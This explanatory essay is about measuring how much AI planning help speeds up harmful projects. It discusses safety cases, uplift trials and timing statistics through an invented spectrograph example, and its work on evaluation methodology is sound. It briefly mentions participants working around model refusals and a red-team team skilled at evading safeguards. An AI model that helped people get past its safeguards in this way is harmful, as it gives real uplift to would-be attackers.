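# Measuring AI planning uplift as saved time, cost and failed attempts

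## How AI can help a project it cannot carry out

Companies that develop AI systems, and the government institutes that check them, use safe stand-in tasks to test whether a new system could carry out a harmful project, such as an attack on a computer network. A system that fails these tests may still give real help to a person who wants to carry out the project. People who take on a long project spend much of their time finding information, choosing an approach, putting the steps in order and working out what went wrong. An AI system can help with all of this while people carry out the steps themselves. This help is called planning uplift, and researchers can measure it by the effort it saves.

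### The inability argument

An inability argument is the claim that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) take this to mean that the system could not do the harmful thing even with every safeguard removed. Developers can base a safety case on an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable.

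*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into steps. A red team, whose members think like attackers, lists the strategies that users or AI systems could use to cause unacceptable outcomes. It then designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those strategies should be able to do. The developer trains the system further on these tasks to bring out whatever ability it has, and the system must still fail them. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out the ability, that the system will not become able to do the tasks during deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real users at thinking of strategies.

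In 2024, most developers relied primarily on inability arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would also rely primarily on inability arguments and that later ones would mostly rely on other arguments. That shift seems to be happening. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case about AI systems that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. The case still rests partly on an inability argument, with a note that future versions would probably drop it.

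The system no longer fails at some tasks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed the hardest simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had yet designed. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours and had no human help. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. The simulated network had no human defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack, but an inability argument for these two models can no longer rely on their failing that test.

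An AI system that still fails at a task may help people do it. Concluding from the failure that the system gives no help assumes that the only way to help with a task is to do it, which is hard to believe. A railway timetable, for example, helps passengers arrive sooner even though it cannot drive a train.

Careful versions of the argument try to fill the gap. Goemans and colleagues accept a set of proxy tasks only if failure on them implies that the risk is of no concern, and they ask for evidence of this from experts or experiments. They also allow for tests of people working with the system, but they define "cannot uplift" narrowly. In their worked example, it means that the system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. A non-expert who stays below that level but gets the same result in half the time would not count as uplifted. They come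 close to acknowledging this in their template's list of further work, which includes a framework that also covers larger or more frequent attacks.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that a developer cannot make an inability case, which argues that an assistant lacks the capability to pose a risk, once tests show that the assistant without safeguards gives people meaningful help towards a harm. The developer then has to argue from the safeguards.

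An AI model that cannot complete a project may still help with it, so a failed test alone cannot settle whether the model is useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests on the design of plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use routinely. The models struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order, and would have failed a pass-or-fail test of the whole job. Yet the institute thinks that AI assistance might cut the job from weeks to days, mainly because the models can find and combine information from many sources on their own. The institute cites no timed trial for this judgement.

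The inability argument holds when people cannot do the hands-on part of a project even with advice, because faster planning then only gets them stuck sooner. A failed test can therefore be good evidence of safety, provided that someone has also shown that people cannot do the steps left to them.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with access to an AI system and what the same person would achieve with only the other resources available. The condition without the system under test, called the baseline, usually allows the internet and sometimes an older AI system. One person cannot do a project for the first time under both conditions, so researchers randomly assign people to one or the other and compare the groups.

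*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Arguments that a system cannot carry out a project usually rely on the AI-alone condition. Uplift is the difference between the other two, and it can be large even when the system alone scores zero. The AI-alone condition is still useful in an uplift study because it shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the system's output.

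In the institute's report, for example, non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The result also concerns written plans, and someone with a feasible plan may still fail to complete the experiment.

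*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that organisations define "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK institute reserves the term for help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses it, and then for changes in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no people in the comparison. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a treatment effect, the usual term in trials, can be negative. It is better to allow negative values when measuring saved effort, because bad advice wastes people's time.

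Researchers also calculate uplift in different ways. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the AI system by performance without it, so 1 means no change. If people achieve nothing unaided, the denominator is zero, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite value as a flag that the system has made something newly possible. Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk with the AI assistant deployed and subtract the risk that existed without it.

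Measured uplift depends on the baseline, and the usual baseline, a group with only internet access, is changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that AI systems write some of what people find online. The baseline group therefore gets some help from AI. If that help improves the group's performance, the measured difference shrinks even though the system under test is no less useful.

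### Planning and execution

Planning uplift is the part of uplift that comes from help with finding information, choosing an approach, ordering steps and diagnosing problems, while people do the work itself. Execution is the hands-on work of handling the parts, running the equipment and making the thing. In the example below, an attempt is one try at the hands-on stage. (Clymer and colleagues use the word for one novice's whole project, provided that it lasts more than two weeks.) A dead end is an approach that people put effort into and then abandon, such as two weeks' work on a design that needs a lens nobody sells.

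The boundary between planning and execution blurs when an AI system diagnoses a failed step. Suppose a person carries out a step, gets a bad result and sends the system a photograph of it. The system names a likely cause, and the person tries again. This counts as planning uplift because the system supplied information and the person did the physical work. But the benefit occurs during execution, where the next try is more likely to work. Researchers who grade only written plans will miss this benefit, and those who count only finished products cannot distinguish it from the person's manual skill.

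Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, ask evaluators to measure five things separately: acquiring information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly argues for measuring success at several points in a procedure and observing how people use the system, including how it changes the way novices react to errors. The UK institute has some evidence that such help matters. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. This link may not be causal, because the more determined novices may have asked more questions.

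Failures of planning can also be mistaken for failures of execution. In a 2025 trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Some had language models and others had only the internet, and overall success did not differ significantly between the groups. One task required participants to choose materials and a method and then do the assembly by hand. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

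Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks. Many participants had requested the right materials along with others, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The original count implied a success rate of 12 in 56, or 21%, at the hands-on step, but the rate could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. This is an upper bound because some of the other 31, who had made planning mistakes, might also have failed at the hands-on step. The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. Planning seems to have mattered more in this trial than the headline result suggested, and the AI systems of the time seem not to have been very good at it.

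Planning and execution are easiest to separate when the work is physical. On a computer, one system can draw up the plan and then carry it out, as in the network test above. Laboratory robots are beginning to make the two harder to separate in physical work as well. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by a language model.

### Four savings and an invented project

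Help with planning can save effort in four ways:

- The project takes less time from start to finish.
- People go through fewer failed attempts.
- They need fewer hours of specialists' time, and less money.
- More people are able to try, because the project demands less of each of them.

Helping newcomers join in is a saving only in a loose sense. It may increase the number of projects, but it doesn't make anyone's project cheaper.

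A harmless example can illustrate this with numbers. An amateur astronomy club wants to build a spectrograph, an instrument that splits starlight into its colours so that astronomers can work out what a star is made of. The numbers are invented and chosen to make the calculations easy.

The club first spends 6 weeks on planning. Some members then buy the parts, which takes 8 weeks, while others learn how to align the optics, which takes 6. Building can start once both are done, 8 weeks after planning ends. Each attempt at building takes 4 weeks and works with probability 0.2. If it fails, the club takes the instrument apart and tries again.

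E is the expected number of attempts. The club always makes one attempt, and with probability 0.8 it fails and expects to need E more, so E = 1 + 0.8E, which gives E = 5. More generally, the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance of success. Five attempts of 4 weeks take 20 weeks, so the expected total is 6 + 8 + 20 = 34 weeks.

Now the club gets access to an AI system in addition to the books, websites and forums it already had. The system compares designs, checks which parts fit together and puts the steps in order, which cuts planning to 2 weeks. When an attempt fails, members show it their test results and it suggests what to change. With a better plan and better diagnosis, the chance of success per attempt is 0.25, so the club can expect to need 4 attempts, or 16 weeks of building. The expected total is 2 + 8 + 16 = 26 weeks.

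| | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Buying parts | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Learning to align the optics, in parallel with buying | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| One building attempt | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Expected number of attempts | 5 | 4 |
| Expected total | 34 weeks | 26 weeks |

The model is crude because it assumes that the club never gives up and that every attempt has the same chance of success, whereas real builders usually learn something from a failure. The totals are also averages, and a club whose first attempt works finishes after 18 weeks even without the AI system.

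The AI system builds nothing in this example. An evaluator who asked it for a working spectrograph would record a failure every time, even though the club expects to have its instrument eight weeks sooner with the system's help.

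## Accuracy scores and measures of effort

Researchers can measure how much an AI system helps by giving everyone the same amount of time and comparing the quality of their results, or by fixing the result and comparing how much effort people need to reach it. An accuracy score, which grades how correct or complete an answer or plan is, suits the first comparison. The second needs a measure of effort, such as time, money, expert help or number of attempts. Trials of AI help with dangerous tasks have mostly used scores. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public trials, only one of which measures time.

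### Two gaps between two curves

Suppose an optics specialist grades the optical part of the astronomy club's plan from 0 to 10, and the club can build from any plan that scores at least 7. A graph with hours of work on the horizontal axis and the grade on the vertical axis would show one curve for a member working without the AI system and another for the same member working with it. A fixed-time study measures the vertical gap between the curves at a chosen hour, while a fixed-result study measures the horizontal gap at a chosen grade.

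Let Q₀(t) be the grade after t hours without the system and Q₁(t) the grade with it. Let T₀(q) and T₁(q) be the hours the member needs to first reach grade q without and with the system. The vertical gap is Q₁(t) − Q₀(t), and the horizontal gap is T₀(q) − T₁(q).

Without the system, the member's plan scores 4 after 5 hours and 7 after 20. With it, the plan scores 5 after 5 hours and 7 after 8. The member therefore reaches a usable plan, one that scores 7, 12 hours sooner with the system. Researchers who stop the work at 5 hours miss this saving and find only one point of uplift, which looks modest.

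A small vertical gap can go with a large horizontal one because unaided work improves slowly. The unaided member gains 3 points between hour 5 and hour 20, or 0.2 points an hour. At that rate, the unaided member would need 5 hours to make up the one-point gap at hour 5. The gap then grows, because the member with the AI system gains the next 2 points in only 3 hours.

The length of the test also changes the measured uplift in grade, though the time saved is 12 hours in every case. If grades rise steadily between the known points, the unaided plan scores 4.6 after 8 hours, so an 8-hour test shows an uplift of 2.4 points. If the plan made with the AI system stops improving once it reaches 7, a 20-hour test shows no uplift.

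Accuracy scores can also overstate uplift. Suppose the system writes a draft that scores 6 after 5 hours, but the last point depends on measurements of the club's own telescope, which take the member as long as before. The plan reaches 7 after 20 hours, as it would have without the system. A five-hour test finds two points of uplift, although the club saves no time.

| | Without the AI system | With it, first case | With it, reverse case |
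|---|---|---|---|
| Grade after 5 hours | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hours to reach grade 7 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Uplift in a five-hour test | | 1 point | 2 points |
| Time saved in reaching grade 7 | | 12 hours | 0 hours |

A fixed-time score is the right measure for people who face a real deadline. If the club had to submit its plan after 5 hours to win a grant, only the plan's grade at that point would matter. But most people who plan a long project can keep working until the plan is good enough, so the horizontal gap is closer to what they gain.

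### Half-hour tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the only trial in that list that recorded time. The trial used GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the trial is now useful mainly for its design.

OpenAI's study included fifty biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Each person worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult people found the task. Specialists graded the first three from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

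Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because of the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would be expected to produce two or three false positives. OpenAI therefore set a stricter threshold, and no difference passed it. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

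OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time. The tasks took people roughly 20 to 30 minutes each, and the median participant finished all five in about three hours. Even an AI system that answered every question instantly could have saved that participant only about three hours, so the trial could not have detected a saving of weeks.

Longer projects also contain work that these tasks left out. OpenAI deliberately set discrete, specific questions, each about a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a whole process. The participants did not have to choose between approaches for a whole project, put its stages in order or abandon a design after two weeks. The club's AI system saves 4 weeks of planning by helping with this kind of work. Multiplying the time saved on a half-hour question, whether zero or ten minutes, would not measure that saving.

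The participants also decided when an answer was finished, so OpenAI fixed neither the time nor the result. Someone who had a good answer after ten minutes might have spent another fifteen adding detail, and the saved time would then appear as a higher score. People with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers and opened fewer web pages per question, which hints that this happened. But OpenAI points out that language models produce long text anyway, so longer answers may not reflect more work.

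The students had the standard version of GPT-4, and OpenAI noticed that they spent a non-trivial amount of time trying to get around its refusals. The experts had a research version that answered directly. A fair measure of effort would count the time the students lost, because people who misuse a public model also lose time to its safeguards.

OpenAI came closer to measuring a fixed result when it counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that score on almost every task, though again the differences were not significant. This count excludes improvements that leave an answer useless, but it doesn't measure time saved, so a person who reaches 8 in half the time is counted the same as one who takes the full time.

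Later trials have given people more time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices that ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. A trial that long could reveal a saving of several days if the researchers recorded when people reached each result.

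### Grading whole plans

Researchers can avoid the problem of small, separate questions by asking for a complete plan. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes such an exercise at RAND, in which twelve teams of three played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

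Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, graded each plan from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues then combined the biological and operational grades into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that is very weak in one area scores lower this way than with an ordinary average. For example, one team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gives 2.37 instead of 2.88.

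Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference of 0.22 points could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range, which began at 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help with planning such an attack.

The skills of each team seem to have mattered more than the models. Three extra teams, all with a language model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the fifteen. The third, a team skilled at getting around safeguards, came first with 5.24. Judging from its chat logs, this result seems to be due more to careful reading of published papers than to the model. The score may also be too high, because only four specialists graded the plan and they skipped the group discussion,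 which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

The exercise was supposed to cover efficiency as well as effectiveness, but the score did not include the teams' hours. In the debriefing, one team said that its model "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature. Another thought that its model might have slowed it down, and a third sometimes had to ask four or five times before it got an answer. A viability score after seven weeks cannot show whether the models saved time. To find out, Mouton and colleagues would have needed to grade drafts along the way and compare when each team reached a given score. They still could not have measured the time to a satisfactory plan, because no team produced one.

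Newer trials with graded answers have found larger effects. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run several in which people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues give the uplift ratio (the score with AI divided by the score without it) for these and the two older trials.

| Trial | AI system | Ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack plans | Two models from 2023 | 0.94 | No |
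| OpenAI, research tasks | GPT-4 | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans, earlier trial | Reported with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans, later trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Anthropic, virology task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 | Not stated |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | Not stated |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | Not stated |

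Within each of Anthropic's last two trials, newer or larger models helped more. Comparisons between trials are less reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in the trial Anthropic reported with that model, but only 1.5 in a later trial of the same kind of task. Vaccaro and colleagues could find no sample sizes for any of the three trials, so it is hard to say how much of the variation is noise. People with Claude Opus 4 wrote better plans, but the ratios don't show whether they wrote them faster.

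In its protocol-writing study, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI multiplied the odds of success by 4.7. Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely". The two statements agree only when success is very rare without AI. If 5% of people succeed unaided, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to about 20%, a fourfold increase. If 50% succeed unaided, the rate rises to about 82%, only 1.6 times as high.

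### The ceiling on ratios

Accuracy scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits the ratio of a score with AI to the baseline group's score. The largest possible ratio is 100 divided by the baseline percentage, so it is 2 for a baseline of 50%, 4 for 25% and 20 for 5%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. No model can reach that ratio if people score more than 20% without AI. In the RAND exercise, the internet-only teams averaged 3.52 out of 9, so even perfect plans from every AI team would have given a ratio of only about 2.6, and a developer relying on the threshold of 5 would have cleared any model.

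A low baseline has the opposite effect, because it leaves room for a large ratio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The figure of 4.16 seems to be a ratio of odds, since 17 divided by 5 is only 3.4 and the paper gives an odds-ratio interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The gain is substantial, but novices with AI were still wrong most of the time.

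The same trial shows that ratios and differences can rank tasks differently. I have worked out the last two columns from the reported scores.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | 0.226 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | 0.309 |
| A coding task from ABC-Bench | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | 0.611 |

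The virology test has the largest ratio and the smallest difference. Novices with AI gained far more marks on the coding task, but the ratio is lower because the baseline score was higher.

Vaccaro and colleagues defend the ratio partly because it has no units, which should let researchers compare very different tasks. That works only if a score of zero means that someone has achieved nothing. RAND's scale starts at 1, for an entirely unworkable plan. Subtracting 1 from every score, so that an unworkable plan gets 0, changes the ratio from 0.94 to 0.91 although the plans are the same. The change is small here but would be much larger if the baseline scores were close to 1.

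Some researchers use differences instead. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises the accuracy or completeness of attack plans, or an attacker's chance of success, by at least 25 percentage points. A rise from 60% to 85% would meet this threshold with a ratio of only 1.4, while a rise from 5% to 17% would not, despite a ratio of 3.4. Differences have a ceiling too, since people who score 80% unaided can gain at most 20 points.

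Ratios of time avoid this ceiling. In the club's first case, the ratio of scores after 5 hours is 5 to 4, or 1.25. The ratio of times to reach a usable plan is 20 to 8, or 2.5, and it would rise to 20 if the AI system cut the work to one hour. Zero hours also means the same thing in every study. A threshold based only on scores would miss most of the club's gain. The system removes 60% of the work but raises the score by only one point out of ten, which is far below both a fivefold ratio and a rise of 25 percentage points.

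A high baseline can also make success rates useless for finding uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which most volunteers completed the laboratory protocol without AI, so AI had little room to raise the success rate. The paper suggests that it would take immense effort in trial runs to find a protocol that resembles the real task and also separates volunteers with AI from those without it. Timing the volunteers partly solves this problem, because people who all succeed may still take very different amounts of time.

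### Scoring the person and the AI system together

Vaccaro and colleagues call their measure harmful capability uplift, meaning how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. They also object that developers usually test a model alone, ask people to judge its answers, or stop a red-team exercise as soon as the model produces something harmful. None of these tests measures what a person could do with the answers.

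Their three test conditions are meant to fill this gap. The AI-alone score also makes it possible to calculate the synergy ratio, which is the score of the person with AI divided by the higher of the person's and the system's separate scores. Suppose the club's AI system, working alone for 5 hours, writes a plan that scores 6, while the member scores 4 alone and 5 with the system. The uplift ratio is 5/4 = 1.25, but the synergy ratio is 5/6, or about 0.83. The member does better with the system than alone, but worse than someone who copied the system's plan. An evaluator who saw only the uplift ratio would underestimate what a member who trusted the system more could achieve.

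Vaccaro and colleagues allow any measure of performance in the ratio, not just accuracy, including items processed per minute. They also want researchers to find out whether AI supplies missing information or speeds up work that people could already do. Their framework could therefore accommodate saved time, but they don't say how large a saving should cause concern. The fivefold example would be a poor guide, because it would count an AI system that cut the club's 20 hours to 4 but not one that cut them to 8.

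Their statistical advice is useful for either kind of measure. Most experiments are designed to avoid false alarms, but in a safety trial a missed danger may be worse, so they recommend enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. They also recommend reporting results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons, as OpenAI partly does in its footnote.

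They also warn against treating a non-significant result as proof that a model is safe. Researchers should decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. For example, the difference and test statistic RAND reported give an ordinary 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better on the nine-point scale. The data therefore cannot exclude a gain of more than half a point. A gain of that size would still have left the average plan well short of satisfactory, which supports RAND's main conclusion better than the p-value does.

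Trials with people take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a regression on earlier trials to estimate a new model's uplift from its scores on cheaper automated tests. They would run new human trials when the estimate crosses a threshold. So far this is only a proposal. If the earlier trials measured only the quality of plans, the regression could predict only quality, however many models it covered.

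### Why researchers still need accuracy scores

Accuracy scores are cheaper than long trials and easier to repeat. The high cost of paying participants, building software and keeping the work secure helped limit OpenAI's trial to 100 people. Once specialists have written a marking scheme, other researchers can apply it to new models. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* used software to grade the laboratory protocols that models wrote, and compared 11 models without asking specialists to mark every answer. However, a model could score well with a bad protocol if it writes in a style the automatic grader favours.

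Researchers can also check whether high scores predict real results. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024 models first wrote protocols that graders judged accurate, and that laboratory work later showed such protocols were feasible. This makes the grades more believable, though it doesn't prove that every well-graded protocol works.

Researchers can skip written plans when people can safely do the task itself. The UK institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial in which 157 people worked on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. Solving a challenge is a definite result, and researchers can record when a participant does it. Nobody can safely test people by having them carry out a biological attack, so graded plans will probably remain common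 in that field.

Measures of effort depend on accuracy, because a fast but wrong plan is worthless, or harmful if people act on it. Suppose the club's AI system produces a plan in 2 hours that specifies a camera too large for the instrument. A researcher who timed only the writing would record a saving of 18 hours, even though the club would wait weeks for a camera that doesn't fit. In some trials, researchers check for such mistakes by counting the fatal errors in a plan.

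A fixed-result study therefore needs someone to decide what counts as a usable plan and to check when people have one. Researchers could grade drafts every few hours, or let people submit a plan, tell them whether it passes and keep timing them until it does. Repeated marking costs more, and the marker's feedback gives people help that real planners may not have. Simpler tasks with an obvious end are easier to time, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has run a pilot with fixed tasks.

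## Measuring hours saved on a task

In a timing study, people do the same task with or without an AI system, and researchers compare how long they take. The result can depend on what the researchers count as finished, which hours they include and how they treat people who run out of time. Asking people how much time they saved is cheaper, but when METR checked such estimates against recorded times, the estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

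### Setting up the study

Suppose the astronomy club wants to know how much time its AI system saves on the optical part of the plan. It recruits 20 amateur astronomers and gives them the same telescope measurements, budget and list of suppliers. The task has to resemble the real work and be long enough for a saving to show up. The volunteers should also be new to designing spectrographs, because someone who has done it before will mostly be remembering the answer.

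The club defines "finished" before anyone starts, so that a quick but useless draft doesn't count as a saving. As before, a plan needs at least 7 out of 10 from an optics specialist, who doesn't know which volunteers had the AI system.

Next, the club assigns the volunteers to the two groups at random. If they chose for themselves, the AI group might be mostly people who are good with computers and would have been quick anyway. In a group of ten, one optician can shift the average, so the club could first pair people of similar experience and then toss a coin within each pair. It could also give everyone two tasks and toss a coin to decide which one each person does with AI. This compares people with themselves, so differences in skill matter less, but what they learn from the first task may help them with the second.

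Everyone in the AI group should use the same system throughout. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, singles out changes to the AI during a study as a problem with little or no precedent in older kinds of trial. A company may update its model or safety filters during the study, so that early and late participants use different systems. To avoid this, researchers can fix the version in advance, if the company allows it.

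The experts also pointed out that people vary in their skill with AI. A volunteer who has never used such a system may spend the first hour learning how, which reduces the measured time saved. The club should count that hour if it cares about newcomers to AI, but if it cares about people who use AI every day, it should train the volunteers before starting the clock.

Researchers should record both active time, which is the time a person spends working, and elapsed time, which runs from start to finish. Suppose a volunteer works for 2 hours, goes out for 3 hours while the AI system compares lens designs, and then works for 1 more hour. She has spent 3 active hours, but 6 hours have elapsed. Another volunteer does the same task without AI in 5 hours, with no break. She worked 2 hours less than he did but took an hour longer to finish. Researchers who recorded only one kind of time would miss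 either the saving or the delay.

### People who run out of time

Suppose the club sets a limit of 8 hours and the volunteers work without breaks, so that active and elapsed time are the same. Four of the ten people without AI finish, averaging 6 hours, and eight of the ten with AI finish, averaging 6.5 hours. If we compare only the people who finish, AI appears to make them half an hour slower.

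That comparison is misleading because only the fastest four people finish without AI, while some slower people also finish with AI and raise that group's average time. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but they stop being comparable when the analysis drops the people who didn't finish.

The simplest fix is to count everyone who didn't finish as having taken 8 hours. The average without AI is then (4 × 6 + 6 × 8) / 10 = 7.2 hours, and with AI it is (8 × 6.5 + 2 × 8) / 10 = 6.8 hours.

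| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish within 8 hours | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average time of those who finish | 6 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Average time, counting the others at 8 hours | 7.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

AI now saves an average of 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, but this counts only the first 8 hours of work. The full saving may be much larger, because everyone who ran out of time needed longer than that. If they had all needed 16 hours, the averages would be 12 hours without AI and 8.4 with it, a saving of 3.6 hours. The full saving could also be negative. If the six people who ran out of time without AI had needed 9 hours, and the two who ran out with AI had needed 30, the averages would be 7.8 hours without AI and 11.2 with it. The club can settle this only by letting people work for longer.

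Statisticians call a time like "more than 8 hours" censored, and survival analysis is the general method for handling such times. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. In a timing study, the event is finishing the task, and the survival curve S(t) is the share of people still working after t hours. The averages of 7.2 and 6.8 are restricted means, which are the areas under the two groups' curves from 0 to 8 hours.

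Survival analysis also copes with people who leave early. Suppose the four people who finished without AI took 4, 6, 6.5 and 7.5 hours, and one of the other six left after 5 hours to catch a train. Counting her as unfinished at 8 hours assumes that she would have failed in the remaining three. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard way to draw the curve, counts her only while she is there:

- At 4 hours, one of ten people finishes, so 9/10 are still working.
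- At 6 hours, one of the eight people left finishes, so the share falls to 9/10 × 7/8, or about 0.79.
- The finishes at 6.5 and 7.5 hours multiply this by 6/7 and then 5/6, which leaves about 0.56.

So the club estimates that 44% of people finish within 8 hours without AI, where the simple count gives 40%.

The estimate assumes that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. That is reasonable when people leave for reasons unrelated to the task, such as having a train to catch, but wrong when they leave because they are stuck. If more stuck people leave from the group working without AI, the estimate makes that group look faster than it is and understates the time saved.

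Some people would never finish, however long they had, so the average time has no finite value. The median, the time by which half the group has finished, still works if at least half finish. Suppose half of the AI group finishes within 6.5 hours, but fewer than half of the other group finishes within 8 hours. The other group's median is then above 8 hours, and the medians differ by more than an hour and a half. It is best to report the share who finish as well, since a saving in hours does not show how many more people finish with the system.

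Survival analysis often produces a hazard ratio, which compares how likely people with and without AI are to finish in the next moment if they are still working. A hazard ratio of 2 does not generally mean that people take half as long. Researchers who want a ratio of times can use an accelerated failure time model, which estimates the factor by which AI shortens or lengthens the time taken.

No method makes up for a small sample. If AI had no effect on who finishes, a gap as wide as 4 finishers against 8 would still appear in about 17% of studies this size. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

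### Developers who chose their own tasks

METR's first large timing study ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is now of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgment still matters.

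METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had a median of 10 years' experience, and METR collected data on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, METR estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate is 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates.

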